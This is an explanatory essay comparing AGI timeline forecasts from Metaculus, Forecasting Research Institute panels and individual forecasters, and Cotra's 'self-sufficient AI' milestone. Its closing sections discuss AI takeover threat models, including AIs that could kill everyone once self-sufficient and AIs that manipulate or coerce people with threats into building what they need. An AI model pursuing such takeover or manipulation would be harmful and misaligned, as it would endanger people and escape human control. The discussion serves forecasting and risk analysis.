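Another question in the 2023 survey gives some support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human level since they began working in it, and extrapolated from their answers at a constant rate. For instance, if a field had covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another 20 years. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But this estimate is for individual areas of AI, and machines couldn't do every task until the slowest areas had caught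 up.

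## Forecasting platforms and expert panels

Forecasting platforms and expert panels try to improve on surveys of AI researchers by recruiting people who practise forecasting, scoring their answers where possible, and defining "AGI" by conditions that someone can check. They have asked the same people about several milestones and different people about similar milestones, so we can compare the effect of the wording with the effect of who answers.

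### The two Metaculus questions

People who cite Metaculus on AGI usually mean one of two questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) or *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Both require a single system to meet four conditions.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes for human in a chat test good enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize | Passes for human for two hours, in text, images and audio, with judges trying to catch it out |
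| Language or knowledge | Scores 90% on Winograd problems, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Answers questions well across many fields of expertise |
| Problem-solving | Beats three-quarters of students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solves programming problems of the kind set in job interviews |
| Learning or physical skill | Learns the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | Assembles a detailed model car from written instructions |
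| Human comparison | A typical college-educated person could easily do all of it | At least some people could do it |

The general AI question is harder overall, but a system could meet its conditions without meeting all those of the other question, because it leaves out the game and the exam. The exam condition also requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT papers. A model trained on much of the web may break that rule, however good it is at mathematics.

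In an early version of one question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, Metaculus used the name AGI for the weaker set of conditions, while acknowledging that they set an "arguably somewhat lower bar" than another of its questions. It later gave this easy target the more modest name "weakly general AI", which is the opposite of what critics accuse forecasters of doing.

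### How the Metaculus dates have moved

The table gives the community's median dates at different times.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Not available | April 2030 | Not available |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 5.2 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.7 |
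| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.2 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, while the median date for general AI moved only three months later. Forecasters may have decided that the models were less capable than they had thought. They may also have doubted that anyone would test a leading model on an old video game, since the question requires a demonstration or a credible statement from the developer. Over the next three months, the date for weakly general AI moved about one year earlier and the date for general AI about two years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that time, but we can't tell from the medians alone why forecasters changed their minds.

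In late October 2026, Metaculus forecasters placed a quarter of their probability for weakly general AI before 23 September 2026. They were in effect giving a 25% chance that an existing system already qualified. This is possible because the question resolves to the date when a system's abilities became public, even if the judges rule on it later.

Metaculus medians have been wrong before. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the community once expected weakly general AI in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than it had predicted in early 2020. That month has passed, and the Metaculus question is still open.

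### What the robotics condition does to the date

80,000 Hours objects that the general AI question includes a robotics condition and doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insight. Removing the condition would probably bring the forecast date closer, while adding the requirements would push it back. Nobody has asked the same forecasters about each version, so we don't know which change would move the date more.

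Robotics could be much of the reason Metaculus forecasters don't expect general AI sooner. In late 2025, their median forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, about a year before their median for general AI. If robotics is the last requirement to be met, the general AI date is mostly a forecast about robots and a poor guide to when AI could do office work or research.

On another Metaculus question, forecasters expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the October median gives January 2030, ten months before the November 2030 median for general AI. A superintelligent system could presumably meet the general AI conditions, so under the nesting rule superintelligence should not come first. The inconsistency may arise partly because different people answered the two questions (357 for superintelligence and about 1,900 for general AI),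 and medians don't add exactly. But it is another reason not to treat November 2030 as the date by which the community expects human-level AI in every other sense.

Metaculus also asks about the consequences of AGI separately from its arrival. Its forecasters expect the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI, far below Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth. Only 35 people answered, but anyone who treats Metaculus' AGI date as the date of explosive growth is predicting faster growth than those forecasters expect.

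### The Forecasting Research Institute's definition

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It also surveys the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey from April and May 2026, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

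- It can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This definition requires high-quality work across a broad range of jobs. An AI that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would still not meet it if it couldn't match a good school counsellor. The definition has a looser cost requirement than the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, and it excludes physical work. It can't be ranked as stricter or looser than Habryka's question about 99% of remote jobs, because it requires better work on a smaller share of the tasks.

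Even the institute's article contains two versions of the target. A footnote describes it as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the best but drops the requirement to succeed in every occupation.

The institute asked for the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. It didn't ask directly when such a system would exist. The median expert put the chance at 80% and gave 2050 as the median year. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

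### Turning the panel's dates into probabilities

The 2050 figure is a conditional median, so it doesn't mean that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives a rough unconditional figure.

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Rough unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Linear interpolation between the last two rows gives an unconditional median of about 2057. Quoting the conditional median as if it were unconditional therefore makes the forecast look about seven years too early.

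The multiplication is approximate because the two medians can come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance before 2100 at 90%, 80% and 20%, and their conditional chances by 2050 are 30%, 90% and 50%. As in the survey, the medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the experts' own unconditional chances by 2050 are 27%, 72% and 10%, with a median of 27%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

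When a panel decides whether a milestone has been reached, forecasters also have to predict whether the panelists will agree. Someone might be certain that AI will meet the definition by 2060 but doubt that most panelists will ever admit it. Their forecast date for the milestone would then be later than their date for the capability itself.

Experts in the same survey also forecast AI's effect on society, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average, they gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to agriculture's, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of something like Karnofsky's transformative AI by 2040, compared with roughly a 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians,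 but it fits Karnofsky's view that AI could transform the world without matching people at everything.

### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

An earlier LEAP question shows that asking about agreement can cause serious problems in a survey. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then say each scenario best matched what had happened.

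Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario described "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints and carry out well-defined hour-long tasks as well as a competent assistant. Household robots can load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help. The panelists had no option for little or no progress, so Bouchard thought the slow scenario might have made a fast future seem like the baseline.

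Calling the slow scenario AGI is an exaggeration. AI in that scenario rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people, and AI can't do half of those software jobs. It would fail nearly every strict definition in use. But Bouchard's complaint about the missing option doesn't depend on that label. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covered progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. This clarifies how to answer the question, but the choice of scenarios could still affect the answers. To measure any such effect, the institute would have to give some panelists a different set.

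Bouchard put the chance of the slow scenario's abilities arriving by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%. That looks far too low for the software part, since OpenAI's agents already complete, without help, about a third of research tasks lasting four to eight hours. The household robots are a stronger reason to doubt that all the abilities will arrive by then. Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a comparable robot until 2032, although their question also included details that the scenario doesn't require.

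The other criticism concerned how the institute reported the answers. The original report said the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. But as titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, the panelists had predicted a share of votes, which is different from a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give that candidate an 80% chance of winning.

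The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and 20% would choose it otherwise. If *p* is the expert's probability of rapid progress, the expected share of votes is:

0.9 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

If an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected share is about 36%. For the expected share to be 23%, the expert would have to give rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

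We can't correct the published figure this way, because many panelists may have misread the question and given their own probability of rapid progress. One superforecaster admitted doing so. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, and the report had described the question in two incorrect ways. titotal concluded that the results for this question would always need a caveat.

The institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about the panel's future opinion, arguing that researchers can later check such forecasts and reward accuracy. He also said that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the question was only one of 18, but thought it was the closest the report came to asking whether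 AI would soon transform the world. titotal suggested asking people both for their own probability and for a forecast that researchers can score.

For the 2026 AGI question, forecasters estimate the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, which avoids the worst of this confusion. Their answers still combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

### How much depends on who answers

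LEAP's experts give much later dates for AGI than Metaculus forecasters give for general AI, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and the Metaculus question includes robotics. In June 2026, soon after the LEAP survey, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 75% chance of arriving by mid-2041. The same calculation as before gives about 25% for LEAP's experts. Some of this gap may come from LEAP's harder target, since its AGI must beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation.

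The institute's 2022 tournament allows a better comparison. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams for four months and explained their forecasts in writing. One question concerned "advanced AI", which had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge. Hadshar places this target between the two Metaculus targets.

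When the tournament closed in October 2022, Metaculus gave 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. The tournament's definition of general AI left out robotics, which made it an easier target than Metaculus' general AI. If the choice of forecasters made no difference, the tournament's date should have fallen between the two Metaculus dates. The experts gave 2046 and the superforecasters 2060, which is 20 years later than Metaculus' date for the harder target. 80,000 Hours treats the two definitions of general AI as the same, which understates the disagreement between Metaculus and the tournament's forecasters.

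Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours thinks they are unusually interested in AI, which might make them more knowledgeable as well as more biased. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record and more knowledge of AI, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. It defined AGI as a system that could pass a Turing test against a top-5% human who could consult experts.

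### The same forecasters with different definitions

The tournament also shows the effect of wording, because its participants forecast several milestones. The last two rows come from a survey that many of the participants answered afterwards.

| Milestone | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, as defined by the four tests | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050 | 45.5% by 2050 |
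| AI can cheaply replace all human labour, or changes the world as much | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World output rises at least 15% above its previous peak in a year | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

The superforecasters thought AI would more likely than not pass the four tests by 2070, but gave only a 13% chance that it could replace human labour by then. These results support critics who say that forecasting when AI will pass tests is a poor substitute for forecasting when it will reach general human-level ability. The superforecasters also considered transformative AI, when defined by 15% growth, much less likely than AGI. LEAP's experts, however, seemed to think AI was more likely to have an impact like agriculture's than to be agreed to have reached AGI.

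Part of the difference may come from how the organisers asked. The tournament rewarded accuracy and had teams discuss their answers, but the later survey did neither. The survey's answers were also inconsistent. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of 15% growth by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although an event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline. About 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, while 38% agreed with the statement that it would arise within 50 years.

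Discussion didn't reliably bring forecasts closer together. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, but the spread among AI specialists rose by 35%. Only nine specialists answered, so one or two people could have caused the increase.

### Which groups have been more accurate

People who expected faster AI progress have recently made more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of developments. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments these leaders predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

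The institute likewise reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that AI's benchmark performance had outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, more than double the 1.5 hours at the survey's launch.

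This is a good reason to expect AI to meet narrow, test-based milestones earlier than the panels say. It is weaker evidence that AGI will also come earlier, because a forecaster can underestimate test scores and still be right that high scores don't mean AI can do whole jobs. LEAP's superforecasters seem to treat the two kinds of milestone separately. They expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, but even assuming agreed AGI arrives this century, they don't expect it until 2047.

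### What disagreement remains under one definition

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* (2026) tracks 15 forecasts that roughly fit one definition, to reduce differences of wording: "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". The forecasters include Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra, Erdil, Amodei and the Metaculus community. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools, also includes its own forecast.

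The forecasters still disagree. FutureSearch's chart of their medians runs from 2026 to 2046, and it includes both Kokotajlo and Erdil, whose 2023 forecasts for remote jobs were 36 years apart. But the forecasters have often moved in the same direction. Most shortened their timelines between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and Metaculus all moved to later dates, and only Todd moved to an earlier one. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. They seem to respond to the same news while disagreeing about how much further AI has to go.

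The tracker's author admits that attributing the shared definition to some of the forecasters is "a bit of a stretch". Metaculus is a clear example, since its question adds robotics and doesn't require AI to do most cognitive work. The author also chose people who publish precise forecasts and whom he considers the most accurate, so their range is probably narrower than the range among experts in general. The tracker can show that some disagreement remains when forecasters use similar definitions, but not how much of the original disagreement came from differences in wording.

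The author also argues against his own forecast. He feels that he can predict which way he will next change his mind, but a well-reasoned forecaster shouldn't be able to, because they should already have made the change. By November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz was reporting in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasters had again moved their dates earlier, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. He thought several of them were responding to facts they should have taken into account months before.

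## AI that could sustain itself without people

Many milestones with near dates, including the definition behind FutureSearch's tracker, leave out physical work. In *Self-sufficient AI*, published in January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone that depends on physical work and is a more concrete target than AGI. Some commentators had been claiming that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI. Cotra disagreed, since the model couldn't yet run a profitable vending machine, but she thought the dispute wasn't very interesting because the term "practically begs to be watered down".

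She defines a completely self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, plus the chips, factories, power plants and robots they depend on, that could keep making more copies of themselves until they ran into hard physical limits, even if every human suddenly died.

To keep running, these AIs would have to maintain the power supply and replace worn-out equipment. They could make some copies of themselves by running their software more efficiently, but further growth would require them to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations. Eventually they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with any pollution they caused.

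The definition requires that the robots and factories to do the physical work actually exist, but it doesn't require AIs to match human performance. AIs that took ten times as long as people to build a chip factory could still qualify if they made chips faster than the old ones failed. They also wouldn't need to teach children or nurse the sick. The milestone is therefore neither strictly harder nor strictly easier to reach than the full automation of labor, which covers every occupation but only requires that suitable machines could be built.

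Cotra also chose self-sufficiency as a milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But self-sufficiency is a precondition for AIs to deliberately kill everyone only if they care about surviving and judge their own abilities correctly. AI Impacts points out that an AI without long-term goals might not care, and that one relying on untested skills would risk its own survival.

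### Buterin's definition

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed something similar in 2025. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, he defines AGI as AI powerful enough to carry on civilisation by itself if it had robot bodies and all humans disappeared. He concedes that this is very hard to measure.

Buterin's definition assumes the AI has robot bodies, so meeting it depends mainly on what the AI can do, while meeting Cotra's also depends on what people have built. An AI could meet his definition while people still ran every power station, but it wouldn't meet hers unless it could quickly make the robots to replace them. His phrase "carry on civilisation" is also vaguer, since he doesn't specify how much of civilisation must survive. Buterin reserves the term AGI for this demanding target, whereas Cotra tries to avoid the term.

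*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), an earlier study of the same idea, was much more pessimistic. It listed 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself and concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century, though human help could speed this up considerably. But Yamakawa got the difficulty ratings by asking language models, so his estimate is weak evidence about the date.

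### Cotra's dates for weaker and stricter milestones

Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would exist within ten, by early 2036. In 2023, her median forecast for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs, a milestone that requires no physical work, had also been 2036.

Later in January, Cotra published probabilities for several extreme milestones by the end of 2026. Because she gave them together and with the same deadline, comparing them shows how much stricter wording changes her forecasts.

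| Milestone | Requirement | Probability by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI research | Firing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25% | 10% |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Beats the world's leading expert in any domain at similar speed and cost | 5% |
| Self-sufficient AI | Could survive and keep growing its population if humans all died | 2.5% |

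Cotra's main route to each of the last two milestones ran through the one before it. If we ignore other routes, she gave a 25% chance that AI would become self-sufficient by the end of the year, given that AI research had been nearly automated by then. She imagined that AIs far better than any expert would work out how to run their whole supply chain with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that companies were then making each year, or with other machines already available.

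Over a longer period, the stricter milestone adds only a few years to her forecast. In a later Planned Obsolescence essay, she defined "parity" in a sector as the point when removing the AIs would slow it down more than removing the people. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports her medians as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. The post's own medians are early 2031 for research and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also includes winning wars.

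The gap between the median dates for two milestones usually overstates the lag between the milestones. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up, which pushes the later median further back. For example, in a Redwood Research forecast, the medians for research parity and for AI that dominates top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but the expected lag is only about 1.75 years if research parity arrives before 2035. The typical lag between research and production in Cotra's forecast is therefore probably less than two and a half years.

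AI can reach production parity without being self-sufficient. Suppose chips last five years, so a fifth must be replaced each year, and the factories normally make enough to replace half. If removing the AIs would cut output by 95% and removing the people would cut it by 90%, production has passed parity. But without people the factories would replace only a twentieth of the chips each year, and the AI population would shrink. This may be why Cotra can put production parity in 2032 and still describe self-sufficiency as a ten-year forecast.

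### Whether robots need better brains or better bodies

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, discussed the same definition, but Lee expected self-sustaining AI to take much longer. His median was 50 years. He put the chance within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it would never happen at 10% or 20%.

Cotra and Lee disagreed first about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra leaned towards thinking the main problem is the AI that controls them, in which case better AI would make many existing bodies useful. Lee argued that their bodies aren't good enough either. Human hands have a fine sense of touch, and picking up a fragile object without crushing it is hard for a machine. He was even more concerned about repairs, because a person can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out in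 a week isn't worth buying.

His evidence came from a simpler machine, Starship's pavement delivery robot. Six years earlier, he had written that these robots seemed about to spread everywhere. They worked well, and the company has grown a great deal, but they still aren't everywhere. This is a good reason to doubt that a working prototype will soon be common. It is weaker evidence about robots that could do most physical work, because they would be far more valuable than delivery robots.

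Lee guessed that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. Denain and Rivière (2026) provide figures for checking this guess in an Epoch AI report, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would currently limit output to about 500,000 a year.

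Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become useful enough for demand to surge at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output were 5 million a year at that point and doubled annually from then on, the total built would pass 100 million in late 2034 and a billion in early 2038, seven and ten years after the surge. Those times match or are slightly shorter than the fast end of Lee's range, even though Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and that robots don't help build robots.

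So manufacturing alone doesn't justify a median of 50 years. Lee's forecast depends more on how long it takes to develop a robot good and durable enough to mass-produce, and neither he nor Cotra had much evidence about that.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a fault on a particular machine.

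Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on much of this work, because automating it is profitable. She added that future AIs might learn well enough to start out bad at the work and improve by reading the textbooks and through trial and error.

Lee's example is a strong objection to the idea that a newly built superintelligence could immediately do without people. It is a weaker objection to Cotra's main scenario, in which AIs and robots take over the work gradually while the experts are still there to correct them. The AIs might also use simpler ways of making chips that are too slow or expensive for human companies. But Cotra's second reply assumes the ability that is in doubt. Learning by trial and error is slow when each trial takes weeks and uses costly equipment.

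### Who would pay to remove the last worker

The interviewer, Clara Collier, suggested that companies would have a much stronger financial incentive to automate a chip factory than to deploy delivery robots. Lee wasn't sure, because replacing the staff would save their salaries but wouldn't be hugely profitable unless the factory also ran much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the manufacturer TSMC can supply, and Collier noted that America doesn't have enough trained workers to expand production quickly.

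Lee accepted that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that factories were short of experts rather than workers for routine tasks, most of which machines probably do already.

Cotra's argument explains why companies would automate most of chip production. It is less convincing for the last few jobs, and self-sufficiency requires AI to be able to do all of them, including those in mines and on power lines. Once a company has cut its human labour by 99%, it gains little by removing the rest. Lee expects the cheapest arrangement to be specialised robots with a person nearby for the remaining 1%. His example is a mine in Chile that still needs someone on site for the few tasks its robots can't do.

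Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will solve this problem. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training. If robots learn physical work in the same way, nobody will need a separate business case for automating each odd job. This is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect because developers had a huge stock of existing text to train language models on and have no similar record of how objects feel.

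She also doubts that regulation or custom would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years after the technology is ready. That seems reasonable for software and chip design, but mines and power stations have more safety rules and owners who are slower to adopt new technology.

### A route without robots

Self-sufficient AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra suggested that superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and machines in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee didn't rule this out, but thought it might take decades. He compared it to flight, where engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in some ways but still can't build anything like a bird.

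Cotra's forecast is shorter than a study of robot factories would suggest, partly because a superintelligence might find another route to self-sufficiency. This also makes the forecast harder to test, because slow progress in robotics would count against the robot route but wouldn't rule out others. Cotra said it was hard to justify a very low probability for such an alternative, but she didn't give her own estimate.

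### What each of them would watch

Cotra and Lee agreed on several signs that would change their minds over the next two or three years. Cotra wanted to track how many humanoid robots companies make, how good the robots' hands are and how well they handle unfamiliar situations. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would push back her date for the robot route. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, and especially their cost and how easily owners can repair them. If cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, he would move his forecast earlier even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs.

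Cotra and Lee would interpret a boom in specialised robots differently. Cotra would count any automation of chip or power production as progress. If few of the new robots were humanoid, Lee would conclude that people were still essential.

Cotra most wanted a map of everything needed to sustain an AI population, and a count of the people still required. She guessed that today's AI depends on tens of millions. Tracking that number as it fell would give a series of weaker milestones. She asked Lee about a society in which AI makes the decisions and a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical tasks. Lee thought AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but would need far more than a thousand people, perhaps tens of millions.

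### Three hard cases

An AI population that could last ten years on stockpiled chips and spare parts would not be self-sufficient, because it couldn't continue indefinitely, but it might look self-sufficient for a long time. AI Impacts estimates that a graphics processor, the main kind of AI chip, lasts about five to seven years. Without new chips, the AIs could therefore run for years, and could increase their numbers for a while by using the chips more efficiently.

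It is less clear whether AIs that rely on a few human specialists count as self-sufficient. Suppose 200 engineers do work that no AI can yet do. If the engineers died, the AIs would have to learn the work before their equipment wore out. With a five-year supply of chips, AIs that needed two years to learn would succeed, so they would already count as self-sufficient despite using the engineers every day. If they needed eight years, they wouldn't. Stockpiles can therefore affect whether AIs count as self-sufficient, but they aren't enough by themselves. Cotra expects a period when nobody knows whether the last few people are replaceable.

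An AI that could run the whole supply chain but is never used to do so also fails her test, unless it could improvise after people had gone. On this point, she has reversed her 2020 definition of transformative AI, which required only that AI could have a transformative effect if people used it widely. She sees the dependence on deployment as an advantage, because she expects companies to race to automate and wants disagreement about that to show up in forecasts. The drawback is that a law requiring human staff at power stations could delay the milestone indefinitely while AI became steadily more capable, so the date would depend more on the law than on AI progress.

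### A near date that may come too late

Khoja had already paired a strict definition of AGI with a near date. Cotra's target also requires mines, factories and robots, yet she thought it would probably arrive within ten years, and she gave it a new name instead of changing the meaning of AGI. Lee accepted the same definition and gave a median five times as far away. Cotra's forecast doesn't show that the charge is false for other people, and she writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can "easily double or triple" the median.

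The date of this milestone also bears more directly on the danger to people than the date of AGI does, because AIs that could survive without us would have less reason to keep us alive. But people preparing for that danger would need an earlier signal. Like Kokotajlo, Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over while still depending on humans for physical work. She adds that they might manipulate or force people into building what they lacked. If they needed only a few hundred helpers, threats or a small number of willing collaborators might be enough. She expects policymakers to find the weaker milestones, which are based on how many people AI still needs, more useful.
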